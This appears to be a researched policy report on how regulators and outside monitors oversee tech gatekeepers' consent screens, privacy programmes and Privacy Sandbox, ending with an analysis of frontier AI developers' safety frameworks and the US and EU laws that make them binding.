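BEUC criticises Meta for warning people who choose less personalised ads that "Your ads will be less related to your interests". The warning is probably true, and people need to know the drawbacks of an option. The stronger complaint is that Meta describes the drawbacks of sharing less data but, by BEUC's account, never mentions the extensive tracking behind the personalised option.

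The ad breaks are a more serious problem. People who share less data may have their browsing interrupted by ads, although Meta could use less data without interrupting anyone. The DMA requires an equivalent service. Meta could argue that it needs the breaks to make up for ads that earn less, but a gatekeeper allowed to recover lost revenue this way could make almost any alternative unattractive.

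According to BEUC, Meta also carries over each user's setting from the previous version. Someone who stopped at the "all set" message in 2024 would have stayed on personalised ads, so the new screen in 2026 would appear with that option already selected. An earlier design that discouraged people from choosing can therefore influence what they choose on the screen meant to replace it.

BEUC adds that Meta has published no proof that it tested the screens for neutrality. Gatekeepers must demonstrate their compliance, so this counts against Meta even if the screens work well.

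Meta's promise had not closed the case, according to heise online's *DMA*, and in May 2026 the Commission still planned to ask Meta and others how many people used the new option and what effect it had. Meta has appealed against the fine. National consumer authorities are also examining whether the company misled users, in part by calling a service "free" when it makes money from their data.

### Meta's case for charging

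Meta bases its legal argument on a 2023 judgment in a German case about how it combined data. The EU's Court of Justice held that people who refuse consent must get an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". In Fortune (2024), Meta says that its subscription follows the court's direction. According to MLex's *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court* (2025), Meta argues in its appeal that the Commission misinterpreted an earlier judgment, assessed the ad-free option wrongly and ignored the views of data protection authorities.

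The judgment supports the idea that a company may sometimes charge. But the court was interpreting the GDPR, while the Commission fined Meta under the DMA, which separately requires a less personalised alternative. Meta could therefore be right that the GDPR allows a fee and still have broken the DMA by offering nothing between full personalisation and a paid subscription.

Meta's *Why the Commission’s Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* (2025) also argues on economic grounds that Meta should not have to provide its services free, since nobody expects this of telecoms or news companies. According to Meta, less personalised ads use almost 90% less data, which makes them less relevant to users and less profitable for advertisers. Meta links its personalised advertising to €213 billion of economic activity and 1.44 million jobs in the EU in 2024.

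Meta is right that someone has to pay for the service, and that advertisers lose something when ads become less relevant. But the €213 billion figure covers all activity linked to personalised advertising, including some that would continue if Meta used less data, so it does not measure what advertisers would lose. A restaurant, for example, could still advertise to people in its own city. The DMA also lets Meta keep showing ads to people who refuse to have their data combined.

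A fee also makes consent harder to interpret. Suppose someone would pay up to €5 a month to avoid tracking, but the only alternative costs €13. They will click "agree", and Meta will record the same consent as it would from someone who likes personalised ads. The click shows that avoiding tracking was worth less than €13 a month to them, but not that they wanted to be tracked.

Meta also complains that the requirements kept growing. In its 2025 compliance report, it says the Commission made requests that "go beyond what is written in the law" (Stieffatre, 2025, *Meta and Apple criticise European Commission's approach*). Other gatekeepers have also struggled to find out in advance whether a design was good enough. But the DMA required gatekeepers to offer a less personalised alternative from the start.

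### What people choose when refusing is free

Other gatekeepers let users refuse without paying. Microsoft offers a less personalised version of LinkedIn, for instance, and Google asks whether it may combine data from its different services. (Apple and Booking.com have added no new screens because they believe that they already ask for any consent the rule requires.)

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) reports that more than 45% of users withhold consent at some gatekeepers, and up to 90% do so on some screens. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concludes that people can now choose "meaningfully".

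These figures show that many people refuse when they can do so easily. We cannot tell from them which designs are neutral, because the Commission does not name the companies or describe the screens. The Commission rightly sets no target for refusals, since a fair screen could produce a high or low rate depending on what people want. A high rate could also come from a screen that steers people towards refusing.

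### Apple's tracking prompt

App Tracking Transparency, which Apple introduced on iPhones in April 2021, has drawn that accusation. An app that wants to track people across other companies' apps and websites must first show Apple's prompt, which offers "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". If the user refuses, iOS withholds the advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same device in different apps. Apple's software enforces part of the user's answer, whereas the TC String on a website only records it.

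The prompt limited tracking enough that Meta estimated Apple's changes would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. But tracking continued. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), by Konrad Kollnig and colleagues, compared versions of 1,759 British iPhone apps from before and after the change. The average app still contained about as many tracking tools as before, and nine apps used a workaround that could identify devices without Apple's advertising identifier. The researchers concluded that tracking individuals had become harder but had not stopped.

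Apple wrote its tracking rules so that they apply mainly to other companies. It defines tracking as linking data from different companies, which excludes its own use of data from the App Store and its other services to target ads. Apple asks permission for that use with a separate prompt it designed. Competition authorities had a similar concern about Privacy Sandbox, Google's planned replacement for tracking cookies.

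In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million for the way it ran the system between April 2021 and July 2023, not for the goal of protecting privacy. The authority objected that Apple's prompt did not meet the legal standard for consent, so app publishers had to show a second one. Users had to agree twice to allow tracking but could block it by refusing once. Small publishers suffered most because they have little data of their own and depend on other companies' data to sell advertising. The CNIL had advised that modest changes could bring Apple's prompt up to the legal standard, which would have made the second prompt unnecessary.

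The authority did not specify a new design and left Apple to decide how to comply. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority fined Apple a further €98 million over the double consent.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, examined the difference between the prompts more closely in its preliminary assessment of February 2025. It found that people could see up to four consent screens in another company's app but no more than two in Apple's own. It also found that Apple's wording encouraged people to agree to Apple's use of their data and to refuse other companies' use. Apple then offered to make the wording, content and appearance of the prompts more neutral and more alike, and to simplify the process for developers. The Bundeskartellamt began a market test of the offer with publishers and advertisers in December 2025.

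Apple could treat everyone equally either by applying its strict prompt to itself or by dropping the prompt for everyone. Dropping it would leave users with less privacy. In October 2025 Apple warned that pressure in Germany, Italy and elsewhere might force it to withdraw the prompt in Europe. An authority can protect both privacy and equal treatment by checking a proposed change against both aims, which requires involving the privacy regulator as well as Apple's competitors.

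### BEUC's report of November 2026

On 17 November 2026 BEUC published *Cosmetic compliance*, which brings together the evidence it sent to the Commission between June 2025 and June 2026. BEUC argues that six gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) probably still break the DMA far too often. It says most of them frequently use biased screens and behavioural techniques to discourage people from choosing alternatives. It also accuses several of stalling on the duties that most affect how they make money, and names Meta and Alphabet over consent.

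BEUC is a campaign group that has coordinated or filed complaints against Meta. It describes the breaches as potential because only the Commission and the courts can establish them. It also chose which screens to examine, so its evidence cannot show how common biased designs are across all the gatekeepers' services. But anyone with an account can check its descriptions of buttons, wording and defaults, which makes them more useful than a general complaint.

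In an earlier assessment, reported by Agence Europe, BEUC said that the DMA was starting to have an effect but needed stronger enforcement. The Commission was more positive about consent screens in its April 2026 review, partly because so many people had refused. BEUC is concerned about people who might have refused if the screens had been different, and it is impossible to tell from refusal rates alone how many of them there are.

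## Can an outside monitor make a self-designed remedy work?

Anyone with an account can inspect a consent screen, but only someone with access to a company's systems can check what the company does with the data afterwards. Regulators rarely have enough staff to do this, so they often rely on an outside monitor. The Commission had not appointed one when Microsoft's choice screen disappeared. An evaluation of EU remedies recommends appointing monitoring trustees by default.

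American and British cases suggest that a monitor's effectiveness depends more on who picks it, what it may see, what standard it applies and who receives its findings than on who pays for it. The regulated company usually pays whether or not the monitor finds serious problems, so payment alone does not explain the results.

### Google and Facebook hire their own assessors

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, settled with Google over Buzz, a social network that had revealed some Gmail users' frequent contacts. In 2012 the FTC completed a similar settlement with Facebook, which had told users they could keep information private and then made some of it public. Both orders run for 20 years. Each company had to build a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an independent professional assess it every two years. The company chose the assessor,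 subject to the FTC's approval, and paid for the assessments.

FTC officials described these assessments as audits that would check whether the companies kept their privacy promises. Gray (2018) read the public versions for *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* and found that the assessments were much weaker than the officials had described.

Google's assessment for April 2016 to April 2018 shows how the procedure worked. The accounting firm EY describes four steps in its *Independent Assessor's Transmittal Letter on Google LLC's Privacy Program*, signed in June 2018.

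1. Google's staff identify privacy risks.
2. Google's management writes criteria for the privacy programme and lists the controls meant to satisfy them.
3. Management states in writing that the programme meets the criteria.
4. EY tests the controls and gives an opinion on management's statement.

Google wrote seven criteria. Gray lists seven similar points from the company's earlier assessments and considers them too vague to mean anything. They include that Google has a written privacy programme, employees who work on it and a process for assessing risks.

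EY tested the controls, one of which required product teams to complete a privacy document before launching anything that affected privacy, and a reviewer to check it. EY interviewed staff, watched controls in operation and inspected samples of records, and says it never relied on interviews alone. But such a test shows only that employees completed the paperwork, not that the product respected users' choices. EY also judged the criteria complete, but only for "the risks identified by Google's privacy risk assessment". If Google overlooked a risk, the criteria, controls and tests could all fail to cover it.

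Gray explains what was missing with an example from a security specialist. An assessor checks that a company has a strict password policy, while an auditor tries to open an account with a weak password.

The public version of Google's 2012 assessment covered every Google product in only 22 pages, and Gray found no sign that anyone had mapped where personal data went. It also did not mention that Google had bypassed privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser, although it covered the period the FTC examined in its case about the bypass. Some of these gaps may be due to redactions. Google paid $22.5 million to settle the case in 2012. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student, had exposed the bypass without access to Google's records, by testing which cookies advertising companies placed in the browser.

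### How Facebook passed

Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, according to the Daily Herald. PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" throughout the two years to February 2017.

Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, was obtaining Facebook users' data during part of that time. The collection took place in 2014–2016 and affected up to 87 million people, according to *FOIA Cases*, a page by the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Most had never used the app that gathered the data, but a friend had. Facebook knew about the transfer by December 2015, when *The Guardian* reported it, but the scale became public only in March 2018.

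The FTC (2019) alleged that many users did not know their friends' apps could collect their information. It also alleged that Facebook had done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules. An assessor could have checked for the second failing by sampling those apps and reviewing what Facebook did about each one. It is unclear from the redacted reports whether PwC tried this. In a letter about how the assessment had treated Facebook's acquisitions, Facebook (2018) pointed out that the order limited the assessment's scope.

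PwC's next report reached the opposite conclusion, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. PwC told Facebook in June 2019 that it could not complete its work but would have found the controls ineffective if it had. It criticised how Facebook authorised outside developers, vetted new products, trained employees and handled incidents such as other companies misusing data.

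The order and the assessor were the same as before, but by the time PwC reported, the FTC had been investigating Facebook again for more than a year and Congress had questioned its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Facebook's controls may have got worse after 2017, but Cambridge Analytica had already collected its data by then. It seems more likely that PwC looked harder once it was widely known that there were problems to find.

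### The 2019 order and what followed

The FTC was already reconsidering its approach in March 2019, amid criticism that it let companies choose the terms of their own oversight, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019). William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this work "on the cheap".

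That July Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order with much stricter rules for the assessor:

- The assessor must do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and may not rely primarily on management's statements.
- The FTC must approve the assessor and can have it removed.
- Facebook may not mislead the assessor.
- The assessor reports every quarter to a privacy committee of independent directors.

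Zuckerberg must also certify personally that the company complies, and the FTC can demand documents and testimony much as it could in a lawsuit.

But Facebook still writes the privacy programme. Critics quoted in EPIC's *Challenge to FTC/Facebook 2019 Settlement* objected that the company was again promising to follow its own privacy policy while keeping the right to change it. Both Democratic commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it did not go far enough.

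A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020. The new assessor reported gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. In May 2023 the FTC cited them when it proposed tighter restrictions, including a ban on making money from the data of people under 18. Facebook's owner, Meta (2024), replied that it had exceeded every requirement for the programme.

The new assessor gave the FTC criticism it could use, which the 2017 assessment had not, although Meta disputes the agency's case. The stricter rules probably helped, but they may not fully explain the difference, because any assessor appointed after Cambridge Analytica would have had good reason to be careful.

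### Privacy Sandbox: a regulator joins the design process

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) became involved much earlier, while Google was still designing Privacy Sandbox. Google planned for this set of tools to replace third-party cookies, which track people across websites, in Chrome. The tools would perform some of the same functions inside the browser while revealing less about each person.

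The CMA worried that rivals would lose their main way of recognising users while Google kept the data from its own services. Google would also control the replacement and could design it to favour its own advertising business. Google offered commitments in June 2021 and improved them after a consultation, and the CMA accepted them in February 2022.

Google promised to consult other companies about its designs, involve the CMA and the UK's privacy regulator, and not discriminate against competing advertising businesses. It also promised to limit its own use of personal data for advertising after removing the cookies. It had to wait for a standstill period to pass before removing them, which gave the CMA time to object.

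According to the CMA's *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes*, Google appointed ING Bank as monitoring trustee with the CMA's approval. ING appointed a consultancy, S-RM, as technical expert to help it follow data flows and understand the effects on advertising technology. ING and S-RM monitored only Google's promises on data use and discrimination, and attempts to get around them, while the CMA supervised the other promises itself.

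ING's first report raised no concerns, and at the start of 2025 the CMA still recorded that the trustee had reported no breaches. This is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it appears, because the limits on data use would have applied only after Google removed the cookies, which it never did. The CMA's *Appendix 1B Comparison of final commitments* (2022) also defines the trustee's quarterly statement as validating the internal measures Google used to stay compliant, which seems very similar to the FTC's early assessments.

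### What the tests found

The CMA learned more from experiments. It published guidance on how to test the new tools, and Google built a system into Chrome that randomly assigned browsers to groups. Google and other advertising companies could then compare results between the groups.

| Group | Share of traffic | Third-party cookies | Privacy Sandbox tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 1% | Used | Not used |
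| Label-only test | 7.5% | Present, but testers avoid using them | Used |
| Full test | 0.75% | Blocked | Used |
| No replacement | 0.25% | Blocked | Blocked |

The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) reports the results, mostly from the first half of 2024. Without cookies, publishers earned around 30% less per advertisement shown, even with the new tools. In Google's own test, these earnings fell 27% on Ad Manager and 15% on AdSense, two services that publishers use to sell advertising space. Without the tools, the losses would have been about 40% and 18%.

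Other results supported the CMA's original concern that Google would suffer less than its rivals. Google estimated that its search advertising would lose less than 10% of its revenue. YouTube would lose between 10% and 20%, which was within the range for outside advertising companies. Advertisers' spending fell by 11% and 14% on Google's two buying platforms, but by 42% to 67% in three outside tests. The outside tests used different methods from Google's and covered different tools, so the gap does not directly measure Google's advantage.

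The experiments had other weaknesses. Some companies that sell advertising space did not pass on the labels showing which group a browser belonged to. Criteo, an advertising company, found that 45% of its spending in the label-only test had no label. The CMA therefore gave most weight to Google's results and to those from Criteo and one academic study, which had corrected for the problem. It also warned that the tools might have worked better once more companies used them.

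The CMA did not rely on Google's headline figures, which left out traffic that Google's tools did not yet support but that it planned to cover later. Google disclosed the omission, and many outside testers did much the same. The CMA examined additional figures that included the missing traffic, and several of them showed worse performance.

### Was Privacy Sandbox a success?

Google published its main results on 22 July 2024. On the same day, it announced that it would no longer remove third-party cookies and would ask users to choose instead. In April 2025 it dropped that plan, and in October it said it would retire several of the most important Privacy Sandbox tools.

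The CMA released Google from the commitments on 17 October 2025 because its concerns had depended on Google's plan to remove the cookies, which Google had abandoned (CMA, 2025). All fifteen respondents to the CMA's consultation opposed the release, and several feared that Google would change its mind again. The CMA answered that it could open a new case if that happened and could fine Google for giving it false information. It did not think a hypothetical risk justified the cost of continued supervision.

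MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments* (2025) reports that Movement for an Open Web, whose complaint led to the case, called the outcome "a victory for the Open Web". Competitors kept the cookies they depended on, and Google did not remove them before anyone had measured the damage. We cannot tell how much of this the CMA caused. The poor results also gave Google a commercial reason to stop, since its own advertising business would have lost money too.

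People who wanted less tracking gained very little. The commitments governed how Google could replace third-party cookies but did not require it to replace them. Their main purpose was to make the new system fair, but its fairness was never tested in normal use. The supervision therefore deserves more credit than the remedy. It produced evidence that Google's rivals could not have gathered alone, while Google could still change course.

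### Technical committees in the Microsoft and Google cases

American courts have used a different kind of monitor in two large monopoly cases. The first was United States v. Microsoft, which ended in a 2002 judgment requiring Microsoft to license the protocols that Windows computers use to communicate with servers. Competitors needed accurate technical documentation to build products that worked with Windows, and Microsoft wrote that documentation.

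The court appointed a technical committee of three experts. Microsoft picked one, the government plaintiffs picked another, and those two picked the third. Microsoft paid for the committee, which reported to the government and could hire its own staff, interview Microsoft employees and read Windows source code.

The committee's engineers tested the documentation by trying to write working software from it, and found many errors. In 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite much of it. The court extended this part of the judgment several times, moving its expiry from 2007 to 2011. But accurate documents did not guarantee new competitors, and scholars still disagree about how much the judgment helped competition.

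The second committee comes from the US search case against Google. The court found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly and, in December 2025, ordered it to share some search data with competitors and license some technology to them. The committee's members must be experts in fields such as software engineering, artificial intelligence, economics and data privacy, and cannot have worked recently for Google or a competitor. They can see Google's source code and algorithms under a confidentiality agreement.

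This committee has a harder job than Microsoft's. Engineers can check fairly objectively whether a document describes a protocol correctly, but Google's committee also has to advise on how to protect users' privacy before Google shares their search data. Removing more detail makes the data safer but less useful to a rival, and Google may have a commercial reason to prefer the safer version. The committee therefore has to judge whether a privacy objection is genuine, much as the French authorities did with Apple's tracking prompt.

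There is little public evidence so far of how well the committee is working. In April 2026, four months after the order, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) was still addressing how to set the committee up. It argues that both compliance with the order and the order's effectiveness need to be strongly monitored over time. Google appealed against the judgment in January 2026.

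### Which powers help a monitor find problems?

The table compares the five kinds of monitor. The company pays in every case.

| Monitor | Who picks it | What it can examine | Standard | Who receives its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Facebook assessors, first orders | Company, with FTC approval | Staff, records and controls, within the agreed scope | Criteria written by management | Company, which passes reports to the FTC |
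| Facebook assessor, 2019 order | Company, with FTC approval | Whatever its own testing requires | The order | FTC and a board committee |
| Privacy Sandbox trustee and technical expert | Google picks the trustee, which picks the expert; CMA approves both | Data flows and internal measures | Some of Google's commitments | CMA |
| Microsoft technical committee | Both sides | Source code, staff and records | Court judgment | Government plaintiffs |
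| Google technical committee | Court | Source code and algorithms | Court judgment | Government plaintiffs |

A monitor's power to run its own tests seems to matter most. Microsoft's committee found errors by using the documentation as a competitor would, and Mayer caught Google by looking at what reached the browser. Access to people and records was less useful on its own. PwC had both at Facebook and still passed the company's privacy programme in 2017.

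A monitor also needs a standard that the company did not write. The FTC showed one way to provide this in a 2017 case against Upromise, which had broken an earlier privacy order. Gray notes that the FTC accused Upromise of submitting assessments that were too narrow. The FTC then required an independent expert in website design to certify that the company's disclosures were clear and that users had expressly consented. This certification is much closer to the order's purpose than a check that the company has a consent policy.

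Regulators benefit from direct contact with the people doing the technical work, because a summary written for the company can leave out their doubts. The CMA talked directly with the Privacy Sandbox expert as well as receiving the trustee's findings (CMA, 2024). In a 2014 case against Consumer Portfolio Services, a car-loan company, the FTC got access to the monitor's staff and working papers. Gray would go further and have privacy assessors report directly to the FTC. She also wants the agency to support people who report violations, since they may know about problems that no sample of documents would reveal.

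Secrecy limits what outsiders can contribute. A company will not open its source code to a monitor that might publish it, and publishing some details of a privacy programme could help attackers. But heavy redaction hid the weakness of the early FTC assessments from people who could have challenged them. A regulator could publish the monitor's scope, its test methods and the problems it found while keeping the code confidential. Under the stricter Microsoft judgment, the government received the committee's findings but could not use them as evidence in court, so it had to prove any violation independently.

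## What do AI safety frameworks commit their authors to?

Microsoft's technical committee could test the company's documents against a court judgment. The developers of the most capable AI models have mostly written their own standard. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and more companies promised to write one around an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve, from developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models.)

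The frameworks commit a developer to a procedure because they deal with dangers that may not exist yet, such as a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer therefore cannot simply list the features it will build, as Apple could for its choice screen.

### How a framework works

The procedure usually has four steps.

1. The developer names capabilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping people make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research.
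2. It sets a threshold for each capability, above which a model would be too dangerous without extra protection.
3. It tests its models to see how close they are to the threshold.
4. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promises to keep certain protections on such models or replace them with something at least as strong. These protections include software that screens for dangerous requests, checks on who gets exemptions from that screening, and rewards for people who find ways around it. Other measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has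 learned, because a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards.

Testing has to leave a margin, since a model might cross a threshold between tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach the dangerous level before its next full assessment. Testers also have to give the model good instructions and tools, or they will underestimate what a determined attacker could do with it.

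Even good tests may not settle whether a model has reached a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

### Three thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set a threshold for models that can do AI research. Anthropic explains that such models could speed up AI progress so much that every other danger would arrive sooner. The table compares one clause from each framework. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, and the table uses High, the lower one.

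| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost |
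| Who decides | Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Google DeepMind; an unnamed internal body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| What must follow | Security research, monitoring of internal AI development, tests of the models' behaviour, published risk reports with outside review | Stronger security | Security that Google DeepMind considers adequate, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
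| Words that leave room | "if we determine", "dramatic acceleration" | "highly performant", "sufficiently minimize" | "acceptable", "or we otherwise assess" |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in August 2026, so that framework may soon change.

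Anthropic's clause is the most precise. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year, and better methods get three times as much out of each unit of it, progress is ninefold a year. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic needs only to find it plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, which is a fairly cautious standard.

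But Anthropic counts actual progress, not how much of it AI contributed. If AI tools doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, progress would look normal and this part of the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace would probably continue, whereas the threshold should catch the start of runaway acceleration. This reasoning is defensible, but the company could depend heavily on AI for its research before this part of the threshold is met. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define.

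Google DeepMind's clause appears to have a stronger consequence, since it recommends the fourth of five security levels drawn up by RAND, an American research organisation. However, the company can accept a lower level if it considers that adequate, for instance because the security matches what other companies apply to similar models. It can also continue developing the model before completing the safety case, which it needs only for release and high-risk internal use.

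OpenAI's High threshold is lower than the other two, so a model should reach it earlier, but OpenAI has to do less when one does. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the High threshold triggers only security controls. At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well as before release. In 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards would be, and it committed to halt further development until it had specified them. Since OpenAI specifies the safeguards, it also decides when such a halt can end.

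None of the three frameworks lets an outsider decide that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's comes closest to outside control. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, can request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers, who may publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third-party review of the whole policy, which checks whether the company followed its procedures but not whether the safeguards are effective.

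Discretion does not always work in the developer's favour. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, which the company had never given a model before. The rating obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards, and no regulator had forced the company to assign it. But an outsider reading the 2025 framework could not have predicted what those safeguards would be. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, described the extra monitoring and security OpenAI was adding. By then, the company already had evidence that Astra might need them.

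### What happens when competitors are less careful

All three developers leave themselves room to respond to weaker safeguards elsewhere. When Google DeepMind judges whether a model that could help attackers is safe enough to release, it may consider whether similar models are already available with less protection, since its own release would then add less danger. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

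Anthropic has changed its approach the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its first framework committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It now commits to delaying its most capable models in only two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, and when it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can show their models are safe but has not yet matched their protections. It remains free to pause at other times.

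Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research. This is a serious argument, because a pause by one company might not reduce the total risk by much. But several developers can use it at once. If one relaxes its safeguards because a rival's are weaker, the rival can later cite that decision to relax its own further. A public explanation makes this harder to hide. Anthropic must publish its analysis of competitors if it relies on such a comparison when the risk from the whole industry is high, and the board and the trust must approve the decision if the comparison plays a major role in it.

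### Scoring twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of frameworks so far. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published it in December 2025. It scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and gives quotations from the framework, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

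Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated the score a company would get if it copied its peers' best practice on every criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 54%, three times the median. For example, if one firm scores 80% on audits and 0% on thresholds, and another scores 0% on audits and 40% on thresholds, their averages are 40% and 20% when both criteria carry equal weight. A firm that copied the better practice on each criterion would score 60%.

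| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks, such as safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis of risks, including thresholds | 17% | 39% |

The criteria come from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Applying them to AI companies assumes that the public may expect similar assurance from them. Three of the researchers had helped adapt those industries' practices to AI in an earlier paper, so they were partly scoring companies against their own proposal. Decades of accidents gave the older industries failure rates to work with, but nobody has comparable figures for AI-assisted biological attacks. A low score therefore partly reflects how young the field is, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge.

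This excuse is weakest for governance. Appointing a senior risk officer or involving internal auditors requires no new science, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero, while Anthropic scored 75%. Governance has the widest gap between the median and the peer ceiling, which suggests that most companies could improve quickly if they wanted to.

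Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. A full statement would give a probability and a severity, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of an incident that kills a thousand people. Most companies wrote that they would avoid "severe" harm or keep risks "acceptable", so an outsider cannot tell when they have failed. Most also scored close to zero on looking for dangers outside their existing list. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including pausing development.

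The scores measure written commitments, so they would underrate a company with good practices and a thin document, and overrate one that writes a good document and ignores it. The peer ceiling is also limited because a practice that suits Anthropic may be out of proportion for a smaller developer such as Cohere. The ceiling still shows what at least one company has been willing to write down, which a regulator can point to when a company claims that a commitment is impractical.

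The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite and Google DeepMind's latest version. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the new version an improvement, partly because it added lower thresholds for less severe risks. But the review finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment and calls the new governance section thin. That section is three sentences long and does not name the body that accepts the remaining risk.

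### Which laws make the text binding?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law lists topics the framework has to cover, including thresholds, safeguards, security, outside assessments and risks from models used only inside the company, but it does not set the thresholds. Developers must publish any material change to the framework, with their reasons, within 30 days, which should help outsiders distinguish sensible updates from weakened commitments.

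The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered, although penalties for several violations could add up. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as violating a framework. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so the law gives a cautious legal department a reason to write "may consider" instead of "will".

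New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever its developer's framework allowed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text much closer to California's. The amendments also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York still has a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days.

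The EU gives its regulator more say over what the frameworks contain. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, which requires a framework that meets set criteria. Meta refused to sign when the code came out, but it must still comply with the Act.

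| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| State in December 2026 | In force | Starts in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who sets the thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer, within the code's criteria if it has signed |
| Who receives the framework | The public | The public | The Commission's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
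| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general | Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. This lets the Commission challenge a weak framework directly, whereas an American attorney general mainly has to show that a developer broke its own framework. But the public sees less in Europe, so researchers and rivals have fewer chances to spot a problem.

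The best-known frameworks may not be the documents that these laws enforce. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and covers its legal duties, including those under SB 53, in separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) similarly published a document on how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. The company still treats its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its practices, including those that go beyond the law.

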